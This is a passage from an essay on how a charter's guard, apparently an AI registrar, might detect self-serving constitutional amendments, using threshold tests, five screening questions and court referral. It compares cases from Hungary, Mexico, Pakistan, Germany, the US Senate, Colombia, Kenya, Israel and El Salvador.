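| Measure | Proposed change | Yes vote | Needed under both tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Dakota, November 2018 | 50 to 55 per cent | 45.7 per cent | 55 per cent |
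| Ohio, August 2023 | 50 to 60 per cent | 43 per cent | 60 per cent |
| North Dakota, November 2026 | 50 to 60 per cent | 43.8 per cent | 60 per cent |
| South Dakota, November 2026 | 50 to 60 per cent | 45 per cent at most | 60 per cent |

Every measure in the table also failed under the existing rule, so the tests would not have changed any of these results. Minot Daily News' *Constitutional measures headed for defeat* (2026) gives the North Dakota count as 96,433 votes in favour and 123,715 against. Under posterior consistency, the measure would have needed 132,089 votes in favour, 35,656 more than it won. Utah's proposal for a higher threshold, which voters rejected on the same day, would also have failed under posterior consistency.

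The tests would have mattered in states where an increase passed. In 2006, Florida voters raised the threshold for constitutional amendments to 60 per cent, with about 58 per cent in favour. In 2022, Arizona voters adopted a 60 per cent requirement for ballot measures that create taxes, with less than 51 per cent in favour. Repealing Florida's requirement would now take more support than it received when it passed. Arizona's requirement covers only tax measures, so a simple majority could still repeal it, but a tax measure now needs more support than the requirement received.

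South Dakota's 2026 measure was the third attempt by Republican legislators in eight years to require more than a simple majority for certain ballot measures, and all three failed, according to Dakota Free Press' *Republicans Get More Backing for Amendment L/60% Threshold in Smaller Counties* (2026). DeCock (2026), in *Did any SD ballot issue pass by 60% in past 5 years?*, found that none of the measures passed in the previous five years had won more than 60 per cent of the vote. A simple majority of voters could therefore have imposed a 60 per cent threshold that none of those measures had exceeded.

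California's legislature proposed ACA 13, a ballot measure to write posterior consistency into law for citizens' amendments. The measure was behind in the unfinished count on 5 November. Its rule would also have covered initiatives on the same ballot, so an initiative to require a two-thirds vote for certain taxes would itself have needed two-thirds, as Ballotpedia News noted. Supporters of that initiative therefore stood to lose from ACA 13 immediately, while public-sector unions such as the California Teachers Association endorsed the measure, according to Ballotpedia's *California Vote Requirements for Initiatives Requiring Supermajority Votes Amendment (2026)*.

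ACA 13 covers only citizens' initiatives, so the legislature can still propose a higher threshold and have voters approve it by a simple majority. The legislature used that route for Proposition 43, which, according to the California Secretary of State (2026), raises the vote needed for local special taxes proposed by voters from a majority to two-thirds. Under posterior consistency, Proposition 43 would need two-thirds of the statewide vote, whoever proposed it. A charter should apply this test to every proposer, because otherwise people who can choose their route will choose one without the test.

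### The US Senate's majority votes

Majorities in the US Senate have lowered a voting threshold without winning the votes it required. Under the Senate's rules, ending debate on most business takes 60 of 100 votes, and ending debate on a change to the rules takes two-thirds of the votes cast. In a manoeuvre known as the nuclear option, the majority leader claims that a smaller number is enough, the presiding officer rules against the leader, and a simple majority overturns that ruling. The vote sets a precedent that later Senates follow, while the text of the rule stays the same.

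In November 2013 Democrats used this manoeuvre, by 52 votes to 48, to let a simple majority end debate on all nominations except those to the Supreme Court. Republicans extended it to the Supreme Court in April 2017, also by 52 to 48. Both changes lowered a threshold from 60 votes to 51, and each fell eight votes short of what posterior consistency would require. The fixed-baseline test gives the same result, because the threshold at the start of any reasonable period was 60.

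The baseline would still have been useful in 2017. The Senate lowered its threshold one category at a time, so a registrar that treated nominations as a single category might have concluded that the threshold was already 51. With a record of the rules from five years earlier, it would have seen that Supreme Court nominees needed 60 votes then and still did.

The change of September 2025, by contrast, mainly took away the minority's power to delay. Republicans voted 53 to 45 to let the Senate confirm large groups of lower-ranking nominees in one vote. A simple majority could already confirm each nominee, so the threshold stayed the same. A registrar that compared only vote thresholds would miss this change, but one that also recorded how long confirmations can be delayed would treat it as a change to the rules, for which 53 votes were too few to end debate.

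Abramowitz and colleagues (2021) cite the nuclear option as an example of opportunism. If changing a rule is easier than winning under it, a majority too small to win may change the rule instead. *How to Amend a Constitution*, a poster by Abramowitz, Talmon and Shapiro on the same research, gives the example of a group that needs a two-thirds vote for its decisions but only a majority to change that requirement. Three-fifths of the voters can lower the requirement to three-fifths and then get their way.

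The Senate's changes failed both tests, but that doesn't make them a capture. Republicans used the 2013 precedent once they controlled the Senate, and any later majority could overturn it as easily as Democrats had created it. Supporters of the changes argued that the minority was using the 60-vote rule to block nominees only because the other party had chosen them. A guard that enforced either test would have left that deadlock in place. Strict enforcement might also have made the minority less willing to compromise, because it would no longer have had to fear the nuclear option.

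### Hungary's four-fifths rule

Hungary's old constitution had a similar gap. A two-thirds majority in parliament could amend it, as Diritti Comparati's *A Flexible Constitution* explains. In 1995 parliament added a clause that required four-fifths of its members to approve the rules for drafting a new constitution, so that no government could write one alone. But the clause did not require four-fifths for its own repeal, so two-thirds of the members could remove it.

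In the 2010 election Fidesz and its ally won 68.1 per cent of the 386 seats, according to The Orange Files' *2010 National Assembly Election*. That was about 263 seats, enough for a two-thirds majority (258) but not a four-fifths majority (309). The new majority repealed the four-fifths clause that summer. The following April it adopted a new constitution by 262 votes to 44, as D&amp;T's *New constitution passed* (2011) reported, while the Socialists and the green party LMP boycotted the vote.

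A registrar that checked only the amendment procedure would have accepted the repeal. The two tests would have rejected it if the registrar had taken the current threshold to be four-fifths, which the proposal was removing. The repeal would then have needed 309 votes, about 46 more than the government had. If the registrar had instead used two-thirds, the threshold for passing the repeal, the repeal would have passed. A charter that contains these tests should say that they apply to any threshold a proposal removes or replaces, even if another clause allows that threshold to be repealed by fewer votes.

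A four-fifths requirement might not have produced broad agreement either. The far-right party Jobbik had 47 seats, just enough to bring the government to the required 309 without votes from the Socialists or the greens.

Fidesz then extended the use of cardinal laws, which take two-thirds of the members present to pass or change. By 2026 the constitution reserved about 35 subjects for them, from family policy to taxation, according to the Warsaw research centre OSW. When Fidesz made a subject cardinal, it raised the threshold for changing that law from a simple majority to two-thirds. Because Fidesz usually had two-thirds itself, it could satisfy posterior consistency and still prevent a later government with only a simple majority from changing its policies in these areas.

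Verfassungsblog's *Constitutional Repair!* (2026) reports that the Tisza party defeated Fidesz in April 2026 and won 141 of the 199 seats in Hungary's now smaller parliament, eight more than a two-thirds majority requires. On 13 July parliament passed the constitution's seventeenth amendment by 139 votes to six while Fidesz boycotted the session, according to bne IntelliNews' *Hungarian MPs push through constitutional amendment removing President Tamas Sulyok* (2026).

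The amendment cut the number of subjects that need a cardinal law. CMS's *Hungary’s parliament passes amendment of the constitution* (2026) lists the subjects removed: the basic rules of the pension system, the institutions that oversee freedom of information, and some operational matters of the central bank and the State Audit Office. A simple majority can now change the law on these. According to Molnár (2026), in *Orbán meg akarta kötni a következő tíz kormány kezét*, the government argued that cardinal laws restricted ordinary democratic majorities more widely than necessary. Its draft kept the two-thirds requirement for subjects the government considered essential to a stable constitutional democracy, such as voting rights and the working of the Constitutional Court.

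This cut passes both tests. It lowered a two-thirds requirement to a simple majority, and 139 votes are more than two-thirds of the whole parliament. Tisza already had the votes to change any cardinal law, so this gave it no new power for now. The cut benefits the next government with a simple majority but not two-thirds, which could be Fidesz or Tisza itself.

A change can pass both threshold tests even if the process behind it was poor. Fazekas, Kádár and Novoszádek (2026), in *Temporary fixes and long-term commitments*, object that the public had only five days to comment. They also call the reduction in subjects that require a two-thirds majority controversial, and think it should have waited for the debate on a new constitution. A guard could have raised the first objection under a notice requirement, but not under either threshold test.

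Bakó questions relying on two-thirds at all. The requirement was meant to force parties to compromise, but Hungary's electoral system regularly gives the largest party two-thirds of the seats. She would abolish most cardinal laws and make elections more proportional, so that even ordinary laws would need a coalition. For the few most important decisions, she suggests a four-fifths majority or approval from outside parliament. For example, voters could approve electoral laws in a referendum, and parliament could need the consent of a certain share of local governments before taking powers away from them. A party that dominates parliament can't meet requirements like these with its own votes.

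Tisza has plans in this direction. In July a representative of its parliamentary group said it wanted a more proportional electoral system to reduce the risk of one party holding a constitutional majority, according to HNonline's *Maďarsku hrozí ústavný chaos. Tisza už chystá reformu, ktorá zmení politické pravidlá* (2026). In December the government published a bill for a 40-member body to prepare a new constitution, with seats for the opposition, universities and civil groups. Gábor's *Így készül az új alkotmány* (2026) reports that the body would have no power to make decisions and that the government would write the final text. Fazekas and colleagues report that, according to public statements, the process will end in a referendum.

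The order of these reforms matters. If Tisza used its two-thirds majority to adopt a new constitution and then made elections more proportional, later parties would find it much harder to win the two-thirds needed to change that constitution. The electoral reform would pass both tests because the written threshold would stay the same, but its effect would be much like that of raising the threshold after a win. Tisza could address this concern by changing the electoral system first, or by making the new constitution depend on the referendum.

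## Testing for amendments that protect themselves or their makers

The two threshold tests miss amendments that secure power without changing the number of votes an amendment needs. The amendment that a bloc of 55 used to give its own board a veto over later amendments passed both tests. The registrar can catch such an amendment only by looking at what it does, as the fourth policy requires.

An amendment immunises itself if it protects itself or its makers from review, reversal or removal. India's 42nd Amendment did this in 1976 by barring courts from questioning any constitutional amendment. Self-immunisation is easier to find than capture, because most of the evidence is in the amendment's text and the rest is in public records. Capture depends on who acts together and what they want, which is hard to prove from the text and a vote count.

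### Five questions for the guard

As with the threshold tests, the charter itself has to contain these questions.

1. Does the change bar review of itself? The guard lists every court, panel or officer that could hear a challenge to the amendment under the old rules, and then under the new ones.
2. Does it make reversal harder than adoption was? The guard looks for any group that could have passed the amendment but could not repeal it once it was in force.
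3. Does it benefit those now in office? The guard lists the people who would gain a longer term, another term, immunity, money or protection from dismissal if the amendment took effect today.
4. Does it remove or refill the body that would judge it? The guard counts the judges who would leave early and the new seats, and records who would fill them.
5. Was it rushed? The guard counts the days between publication of the text and the final vote, and records whether the proposers gave reasons and answered objections.

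General wording can hide whom an amendment affects. In 2016 Türkiye passed an amendment that lifted the immunity of members of parliament without naming any of them. The Venice Commission found in its *Opinion on the Suspension of the Second Paragraph of Article 83* that the change concerned 139 identifiable deputies, and called it a misuse of the amendment procedure. Most of the 139 belonged to opposition parties, so the guard should list who loses from an amendment as well as who gains.

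Delaying a change until after an election can show how much it depends on its present beneficiaries, because supporters who want the rule for its own sake lose little by waiting. Navot and Roznai (2019) describe how Israeli judges developed a doctrine against misusing the power to write constitutional law. In January 2024 Israel's Supreme Court used such reasoning to postpone, by six votes to five, a law that made it harder to declare a prime minister unfit for office. The law was plainly written for Benjamin Netanyahu, who was on trial, and the judges held that it could apply only from the next parliament.

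In the association, the five questions about lowering the threshold from 75 to 60 have the same answers whether a bloc is behind the vote or active members are trying to rescue the charter. If notice was adequate, all five answers are no, and the registrar puts the change into effect. Suppose there is a bloc, and a month later its 60 members vote to give their own people every board seat and raise the threshold to 95. Sixty members can pass this amendment, but repealing it would take 95, and the bloc's candidates benefit from it. The registrar can therefore help the stuck association and still stop the takeover without finding out whether a bloc exists.

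A more careful bloc would leave the threshold at 60 and win the board seats at the next ordinary election, so the registrar would have no second amendment to examine.

### Where Landau, Roznai and Pou Giménez disagree

The questions draw on more than a decade of argument about leaders who amend constitutions to stay in power. Landau (2013) named the practice in *Abusive Constitutionalism*. He observed that military coups had gone out of favour and that would-be autocrats in countries such as Hungary, Egypt and Venezuela were reworking constitutions to make themselves hard to remove and to disable or pack the courts. Such countries still hold elections but become much less democratic.

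Landau was pessimistic about the remedies. One is the doctrine of unconstitutional constitutional amendments, under which judges strike down amendments that conflict with a constitution's basic principles. He thought judges would find the doctrine hard to use against this kind of change, and autocrats would find it easy to avoid.

The legal scholar Yaniv Roznai has more confidence in courts. He proposes a sliding scale, which *Balancing Unconstitutional Constitutional Amendments* (Çapar, 2024) describes as a "spectrum of judicial review" paired with a "spectrum of amendment power". The more an amendment process resembles the making of a constitution, with wide participation and real debate, the more judges should defer to the result. A guard that followed Roznai would review a change less strictly if members had debated it for a year than if it had passed at a single meeting.

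Pou Giménez (2025), in *Assessing Constitutional Amendment*, argues that the doctrine is too weak. Judges chosen by an autocrat can use it to approve what the autocrat does. And once harmful amendments are part of a constitution, a court that defends the constitution's identity may end up defending them. She distinguishes internal standards of legitimacy, which come from the law, from external moral standards, which concern who made an amendment, how they adopted it, what it contains and whether they justified it. She wants people to use the external standards openly in the press, citizens' assemblies and universities, including against amendments that are legal.

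Roznai also thinks an amendment can be legal but illegitimate, which he describes as "kosher but it stinks". But he warns that ideas of legitimacy vary between people, places and times, so arguments detached from the law may weaken the rule of law. Pou Giménez accepts this risk because courts alone are not enough.

They also differ about foreign examples. Landau and his co-author Rosalind Dixon propose that judges check their reasoning against the shared practice of constitutional democracies, to avoid simply enforcing their own politics. Pou Giménez expects that practice to become less persuasive as more of those democracies decline.

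An AI registrar has good reason to stay with internal standards, because members wrote the five questions into their charter but never asked for the registrar's moral opinion. The registrar can check the record for some of the misuses Roznai lists, including hasty and self-serving amendments. Deciding whether an amendment dismantles minority rights, another misuse on the list, can take much more judgement. The registrar can still help members apply Pou Giménez's external standards by publishing what it found about the procedure and the reasons given.

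Çapar proposes that judges weigh the power to amend against the power to review, using a formula that courts already apply to conflicts between rights. He applies it to two Colombian cases. In 2005 the Constitutional Court allowed an amendment that let President Álvaro Uribe run for a second term, and in 2010 it blocked a referendum on a third term. The answer to the question about benefits to people in office is yes in both cases. To distinguish them, a guard would have to assign weights to the harms, and members would find those weights much harder to check than a list of names.

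### Mexico's bar on challenges, October 2024

In September 2024 Mexico adopted a judicial reform, which opponents then challenged in court. The reform has voters elect all judges. It also cut the Supreme Court from 11 justices to nine and lowered the votes needed to strike down a law from eight to six.

After a federal judge ruled against the reform, the governing party, Morena, drafted a further amendment to stop such cases. Bloomberg's *Mexico Senate Votes to Shield Judicial Reform From Top Court Scrutiny* (2024) reports that the Senate passed it by 85 votes to 41, one vote more than two-thirds. The lower house passed it six days later by 340 votes to 133, according to Mexico News Daily's *Congress passes reform blocking court review of constitutional changes*. By 31 October a majority of the states had ratified it. International IDEA's *Mexico* (2024) explains that the amendment bars every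 kind of case that people had used to challenge constitutional changes. A transitional clause applied the bar to pending cases.

The Supreme Court nevertheless considered the judicial reform on 5 November. Seven of the 11 justices voted to invalidate parts of it, one short of the eight required, according to Reuters' *Mexico Supreme Court fails to block some elements of judicial reform* (2024). Justice Alberto Pérez Dayán, who did not favour the reform, voted with the three justices seen as close to the government.

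The court also disagreed about how many votes it needed. *SCJN Closes Judicial Reform Debate in Morena's Favor* (Dillon, 2024) notes that the constitution by then required only six, which would have been enough for the seven justices to win. Chief Justice Norma Piña tried to have the court adopt that number and failed, according to Mexico News Daily's *Mexico to move forward with judicial elections after Supreme Court stalemate*. But the number came from the reform the justices were judging, which had set it for a court of nine. A guard needs a rule for such cases, and the safest, which would have helped the government here, is that an amendment under challenge cannot set the majority for its own review.

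The October amendment barred review of itself. Repealing it required the same votes as adopting it, two-thirds of each chamber and a majority of states. It gave nobody a longer term or personal immunity, but it made the governing party's reforms much safer from court challenges. The amendment did not change the Supreme Court's membership, although the September reform had already arranged to replace its members. Voters chose the new justices in June 2025, on a turnout of about 13 per cent.

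The amendment was quick. JeffreyGroup (2024), a consultancy, counts fewer than eight working days for approval by both chambers and 23 state legislatures. But Pou Giménez writes that the country's Congress often amends the constitution with minimal debate, and counts about 800 changes by article. If the guard compared a proposal only with the country's usual practice, it would treat haste as normal. The charter should therefore set a minimum number of days.

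Pou Giménez confirms that the court had developed no theory of implied limits on amendments and did not even check whether they followed the procedure. Morena's supporters could therefore say that the bar only codified what judges already did. But seven justices were ready to strike down part of this amendment, so the bar blocked judicial review just after it had become possible.

### Pakistan's 27th Amendment

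Pakistan's amendment of November 2025 benefited particular people much more directly. It gave the president lifelong immunity from criminal proceedings, except during any later period in public office, and gave similar protection to Field Marshal Asim Munir, the head of the army. It also made Munir chief of all the armed forces. Parliament can now strip him of his rank only through the procedure for impeaching a president, which requires a two-thirds vote of both houses sitting together.

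The government introduced the bill in the Senate on 8 November. Two days later it won 64 votes there, exactly two-thirds of the 96 seats, with the help of two senators who broke with the opposition. The National Assembly passed an altered version on 12 November by 234 votes to four, ten more than it needed. The next day, the Senate accepted the changes and President Asif Ali Zardari signed the amendment, which gave him immunity.

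The amendment also created a Federal Constitutional Court and gave it the constitutional cases the Supreme Court used to hear. The president appointed the first judges on the prime minister's advice. Two senior Supreme Court judges resigned in protest.

A guard that looked only for new wording that barred review could miss a change in who does the reviewing. Since 1985 Pakistan's constitution has barred courts from questioning amendments, but in 2015 most of the Supreme Court's judges held that they could do so anyway. In 2025 the government could leave the old wording unchanged, because any challenge to the 27th Amendment would go to judges it had just selected. *Abusive Judicial Review* (Landau and Dixon, 2020) explains why a government might prefer choosing the judges to abolishing review. Courts often have more public trust than politicians, so an antidemocratic change is harder to recognise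 and resist when a court has approved it.

### Hungary's Fourth Amendment and the changes before it

On 11 March 2013 Hungary's parliament passed the Fourth Amendment to its new constitution by 265 votes to 11, with 33 abstentions. Since then the Constitutional Court has been able to check only whether parliament followed the correct procedure in adopting an amendment. The Fourth Amendment also ended the legal force of the court's rulings from before 2012 and put into the constitution several rules that the court had recently struck down.

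As in Mexico, the government could say it was confirming existing practice, because in 2011 the court had declined to review the content of amendments. But the judges suggested in a December 2012 ruling that an amendment might also have to meet substantive requirements, and the bar came less than three months later.

Fidesz had already refilled the court before the Fourth Amendment, by taking control of judicial nominations in 2010 and enlarging the court from 11 to 15 judges in 2011. A guard that examined each amendment separately would answer no to the fourth question in 2013 and miss the Fourth Amendment's connection to those earlier changes.

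Hostovsky Brandes and Roznai, in *When the First Brick falls of the Fortress of Democracy*, recommend that courts judge an amendment together with earlier ones and look especially hard at changes to the courts, because weakening the judges makes later steps easier. The registrar can do something similar by applying the five questions to the combined effect of all amendments within a set period, perhaps the same five years as in the fixed-baseline test.

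Looking back at earlier amendments does not help with the first amendment in a series. In July 2023 Israel's parliament stopped courts from reviewing whether the decisions of the government and its ministers were reasonable. The government called this a minor change, but it had already announced a much larger plan to weaken the courts. On 1 January 2024 the Supreme Court struck the change down by eight votes to seven. It relied on the harm done by that amendment alone, and Chief Justice Esther Hayut declined to consider bills that had not passed, since nobody could know their final form.

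Hostovsky Brandes and Roznai agree with the result but would allow judges to act on a milder first step under two conditions. Democracy in the country must already be eroding, with clear evidence that more erosion is planned, and the measure must directly threaten a key safeguard such as the courts. Israel met the first condition unusually clearly, because ministers spoke openly about what they planned next.

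Hayut's caution suits an AI registrar better. If planned amendments counted against the one under review, an opponent could block a harmless proposal by submitting an alarming one alongside it. The registrar can tell members about other pending proposals but base its answers to the five questions only on what has already passed and the amendment under review.

### Germany's protection for its Constitutional Court

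Until the end of 2024, an ordinary statute set many of the rules for Germany's Constitutional Court, so a simple majority in the Bundestag could have added judges or shortened future terms. Supporters of stronger protection pointed to Poland, where a governing majority had used ordinary laws to disable the constitutional court from 2015 onwards.

On 19 December 2024 the Bundestag voted by 600 to 69 to put the court's structure into the Basic Law. The text now provides for two panels of eight judges, who serve 12-year terms, cannot be re-elected and must retire at 68. The Bundesrat approved the change the next day. The governing Social Democrats and Greens had sponsored it with the Free Democrats and the largest opposition party, the Christian Democrats.

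Like Fidesz's cardinal laws, this stopped a simple majority from changing the law on subjects it had previously controlled. Most commentators still saw it as protective. The five questions show part of the difference between the two cases.

| Question | Mexico, October 2024 | Pakistan, November 2025 | Hungary, March 2013 | Germany, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does it bar review of itself? | Yes | It kept an old bar and moved challenges to a new court | Yes, except on procedure | No |
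| Is it harder to repeal than to adopt? | No | No | No | No |
| Does it benefit people in office? | Not personally | Yes, including the president who signed it | Not personally | Yes, the sitting judges |
| Does it remove or refill the body that would judge it? | The September reform did | Yes | Changes in 2010 and 2011 did | No |
| How long did it take? | Under eight working days, including the states | 5 days | 31 days | Ten weeks from first debate to Bundestag vote |

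The answer to the question about reversal is no in all four cases, because each amendment needed as many votes to repeal as to adopt. The guard could instead compare the amendment with the law it replaced and record whether the subject had become harder to change. The answer would then be yes for Germany, for Pakistan's protection for Munir, and for the rules that Hungary moved into its constitution. The original question is still worth keeping because it catches the association's board veto and the increase to 95 votes.

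Asking who benefits from an amendment misleads the guard unless it also records who made the change. Germany's 16 constitutional judges gained protection from early removal, a more personal benefit than any official gained in Mexico or Hungary, but they had no vote on the amendment. Pakistan's president signed the amendment that gave him immunity. Self-immunisation means protecting an amendment's makers, so only Pakistan's amendment should count as an example of it.

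Germany differs most clearly from the other three countries in judicial review and court membership. The German court kept its power to review amendments, including this one, against Article 79(3), and no judge joined or left the court because of the change. In each of the other three countries, a recent change had given the governing side a way to replace judges or choose new ones, and Mexico and Hungary had also restricted review. A guard that flagged any amendment with a yes to the first or fourth question, counting earlier changes within five years, would flag the amendments in those three countries but not Germany's. This is only weak support for the test, because commentators had largely formed their views of all four cases before anyone applied it.

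Speed is a less decisive test. The German amendment had the longest debate, but it passed three days after Chancellor Olaf Scholz lost a vote of confidence. In the Bundestag elected the following February, the sponsoring parties that still had seats held 413 of 630, seven short of two-thirds. They had hurried to pass the amendment before they lost their two-thirds majority, as a party entrenching itself might do.

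Skipping a step can also be fairly harmless. Belgium's parliament normally has to list the articles it wants to amend, and an election must take place before it can amend them. In 2012 it changed the amendment rule itself, Article 195, to allow a one-time revision of many articles that were not on the list. Pou Giménez finds it hard to classify this as either legal or illegal, but the government, the Venice Commission and much of the legal profession accepted it. A registrar following the second policy might have refused the later amendments for missing a step. It would have had less reason to refuse them if it had used the five questions, since the exception was temporary, protected nobody in office and did not affect the courts.

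The German amendment also has a gap that none of the questions would reveal. Choosing a constitutional judge takes a two-thirds vote, but that requirement is still in an ordinary statute, so a simple majority could repeal it and then fill each vacancy alone.

### Objections to the test

Choosing these questions is political, even if answering them is mostly counting. Someone who thinks judges have too much power can fairly object that the fourth question makes every reform of a court suspect. The test also misses judges who enlarge their own powers when no one has proposed an amendment, as it would have in Honduras in 2015. I-CONnect's *Putting Abusive Constitutionalism and Populism in Perspective* similarly criticizes the remedies that Landau and others propose as "needlessly conservative", warning that distrust of constituent assemblies may block just changes along with dangerous ones.

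The best defence of the test is that its five questions apply to everyone. Hungary's amendment of July 2026, which removed President Tamás Sulyok and left the public only five days to comment, would do badly on speed even though its sponsors presented it as a repair of Fidesz's constitution. A reformer can usually pass by dropping the parts that protect the reform from challenge. But the test is hardest on people who inherit a packed court, because they may need to replace its members, which would mean answering yes to the fourth question. The five questions provide no way to tell that repair from a new capture. Pou Giménez has the same worry about courts that protect an already damaged constitution.

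People also disagree about what counts as capture. Pou Giménez gives the example of compulsory retirement for judges. It can bring in new people and widen opportunity, but governments in Poland and Hungary used it to remove independent judges. The guard can report how many judges would leave on the first day, how many would otherwise have stayed, and who would choose their successors, without deciding whether the change is capture. Members who disagree about that can still check these facts.

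If the charter publishes the test, people will draft amendments to evade it. Varol (2015) found that existing safeguards, which focus on open defects in a democracy, had helped conceal hidden ones. International IDEA's *Parliamentary Rules, Democratic Backsliding and Resilient Design* adds that writing too much into the rules "often produces new levers for manipulation". The requirement to wait is one such lever, since a minority could use it to delay an urgent reform until it is too late.

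Drafters can evade the questions by leaving review in place, taking nothing for themselves and keeping repeal as easy as adoption, but this gives their opponents a better chance of undoing the change later. Splitting an amendment into several parts does not help them if the guard assesses the combined effect of all amendments from the last five years. Scheppele (2018), in *Autocratic Legalism*, observes that leaders who dismantle constitutions by law often copy one another's methods, so questions based on past cases should catch many of the imitators, but not someone who invents a new method. Members should therefore be able to add questions, but a new question should apply only to proposals made after its adoption. Otherwise, a majority could write one to defeat a proposal it disliked.

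Some democracies lawfully have no judicial review of amendments. Norway's constitution forbids amendments that contradict its spirit and principles, but Norwegian judges do not see enforcing that limit as their role. France's Constitutional Council held in 2003 that it had no power to review amendments. A test that treated the absence of review as a sign of capture would wrongly flag both countries.

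The first question avoids this because it concerns a change. The answer is no for an association that never had a disputes panel, and yes for one that abolishes its panel's power over amendments. A yes should count for more if a challenge is pending, as in Mexico, because the amendment then decides a case its makers might have lost. If members want to end review for ordinary reasons, such as cost, they can let pending cases finish and apply the new rule only to amendments adopted after the next board election.

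## Referring the question to a court

When members disagree about whether a change is lawful, the registrar can also leave the decision to a court. Under this third policy, it keeps the old threshold in force until the court rules.

### Reasons for referral, and its limits

Judges can find out things that the registrar can't, because they can question witnesses under oath. A judge might learn that 60 members of the association had agreed to vote together, which neither the text of a proposal nor the tally reveals. Judges also publish their reasons, so the losing side knows what to fix or appeal.

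Courts have recognised authority as well. O'Keefe and colleagues say that one advantage of having AI agents follow the law instead of moral principles is that people already have an accepted way to settle disagreements about what the law means. A registrar that interprets the charter on its own lacks this authority. Issacharoff (2019) sees a particular role for courts in stopping entrenched officeholders from escaping accountability to voters, though he warns that judges may be tempted to take over the work of failing governments.

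Judges are accountable in ways that software isn't. They sign their decisions, and a higher court can reverse them in most cases. If an AI registrar misreads the charter, members may have nobody to hold responsible except a developer they have never met.

The most obvious drawback is delay. El Salvador's constitutional court took more than two and a half years to strike down the longer terms that deputies had voted for in April 2015. In the association where active members are trying to rescue the charter, those members have already won the vote, so waiting does no harm by itself. But a judge might find a defect in the notice after a year and order a new vote. If 2 per cent of voters drop out each year, about 74 of the 76 supporters will still be voting by then, one fewer than they need.

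Some courts, like France's Constitutional Council, also decline to review amendments, so a registrar that relied on such a court would again accept every valid change. The worst case is when one side in the dispute already controls the court.

### The unconstitutional constitutional amendment

A court needs no special theory to reject an amendment that skipped a required step. Judges who reject one that followed every step rely on the doctrine of the unconstitutional constitutional amendment. The usual argument is that the constitution creates the power to amend, so whoever holds that power may change the constitution but not replace it. Germany's Basic Law lists what amendments may not touch, while judges elsewhere have inferred the limits. India's Supreme Court held in 1973, by seven votes to six, that parliament could not destroy the constitution's "basic structure". Critics object that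 the doctrine lets a few unelected judges overrule a very large majority. The legal scholar Adrienne Stone adds that being easy to change may be part of a constitution's identity, in which case judges who limit amendment are altering that identity. The doctrine also does not specify how low a voting threshold can go, so two careful judges could disagree about a cut from 75 votes to 60.

### Colombia, Kenya and Israel

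In September 2009 Colombia adopted a law calling a referendum on whether President Álvaro Uribe could run for a third term. In 2005 the Constitutional Court had allowed him to seek a second term, by seven votes to two. On 26 February 2010 it struck down the referendum law by the same margin (JURIST, *Colombia constitutional court strikes down Uribe third term referendum law*, 2010).

Much of the ruling concerned procedure. The Corte Constitucional's *Comunicado No. 9* (2010) reports that the petition campaign spent more than six times the legal limit and accepted individual donations up to almost 30 times the limit. Congress began work without the official certificate that the campaign had obeyed the rules. Citizens had signed a petition to let a president return after a break, but a Senate committee changed the text to allow a consecutive third term. One chamber met at five past midnight,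 about 18 hours before the decree calling the session appeared in the official gazette. A registrar that accepted every valid change could have caught some of these defects, such as the altered text and the late decree.

The court also held that the law would replace basic parts of the constitution, including the separation of powers and the rule that the presidency changes hands. Çapar quotes the court's concern that a president in office for 12 years would serve alongside officials he had chosen and whose job was to check him.

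It helped that the Colombian court reviews such a law automatically, so nobody had to bring a case, and does so before the referendum, so the judges did not have to overturn a popular vote. Uribe also said he would respect the ruling, according to AS/COA's *Colombian Court Blocks Third Term for Uribe*. The case is good evidence that a court can stop a popular president who is willing to obey it, but weak evidence about one who is unwilling.

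An appeal can reject much of the reasoning behind a ruling and still reach the same result, as happened in Kenya. The Building Bridges bill grew out of a truce between President Uhuru Kenyatta and his rival Raila Odinga, and would have created a prime minister and 70 new constituencies. The High Court blocked it in May 2021, partly because it found that Kenya's constitution has a basic structure that ordinary amendments cannot alter. The Court of Appeal agreed in August. On 31 March 2022 the Supreme Court rejected that doctrine by six votes to one but still stopped the bill. Six of the seven judges held that a president cannot use the procedure for citizens' initiatives, and five found that Kenyatta had done so.

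A registrar that applied the High Court's theory to other proposals would have refused them for ten months on grounds that the Supreme Court then rejected. It should therefore wait for the final appeal before treating a ruling as a general rule. The decisive question in Kenya was who had proposed the bill, which is the first thing a registrar checks. The judges could not answer it from the names on the petition and had to look at how the initiative began.

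On 1 January 2024 Israel's Supreme Court held, by 12 votes to three, that it could review the country's Basic Laws, which serve as its constitution, in extreme cases. It struck down the 2023 limit on judicial review by only eight votes to seven. Two of the eight had retired in October, and Israeli law gave them three months to finish pending cases. If the court had ruled a few weeks later without them, the limit would have survived by seven votes to six. The outcome therefore depended on the date of the ruling, even though nobody had packed the court. The judges were also ruling on the extent of their own power, which gave the losing side a reason to distrust them.

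### El Salvador's two courts

On 1 May 2021, its first day in office, El Salvador's new Legislative Assembly voted to remove all five judges of the constitutional court. Hernández (2025) writes in *Presidential reelection and unconstitutional mutations in El Salvador* that the Assembly followed no proper procedure and presented the removal as protecting the public from the court's pandemic rulings.

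The judges responded at 8.22 that evening with the Sala de lo Constitucional's *Mandamiento judicial de inconstitucionalidad* (2021). They declared their own removal unconstitutional on the grounds that the Assembly had given them no hearing and wanted to get rid of a check on the president. They ordered the ruling to take effect as soon as it appeared on social media because the situation was so grave. The Assembly installed five new judges anyway.

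The new judges inherited a case that their predecessors had agreed to hear in February. A citizen wanted Nancy Díaz de Martínez to lose her political rights for publicly supporting President Nayib Bukele's re-election, an offence under the constitution. On 3 September all five new judges signed the Sala de lo Constitucional's *Pérdida de derechos de ciudadanía* (2021), which dismissed the case. They found press reports of her statements insufficient as proof, which was enough to dismiss the case, but they also ordered the electoral tribunal to let a sitting president run for a second consecutive term. They acknowledged that the court's membership had changed since February and said earlier judges had misread the constitution.

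About 12 hours after the ruling appeared, the electoral tribunal announced that it would comply, according to La Prensa Gráfica's *TSE y Sala confeccionan reelección a la medida de Nayib Bukele* (2021). An AI registrar that always deferred to the sitting court would also have complied, probably within seconds.

### Abusive judicial review

Landau and Dixon had described this danger a year earlier in *Abusive Judicial Review*. They use the term for rulings in which judges intentionally undermine the minimum core of electoral democracy, which they define as free and fair elections and some independent checks on the elected government. In the weak form, judges uphold what an antidemocratic government has done. In the strong form, judges undermine democracy themselves, for example by abolishing term limits or banning opposition parties. El Salvador's ruling of September 2021 and the Honduran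 ruling of 2015 both fit the strong form.

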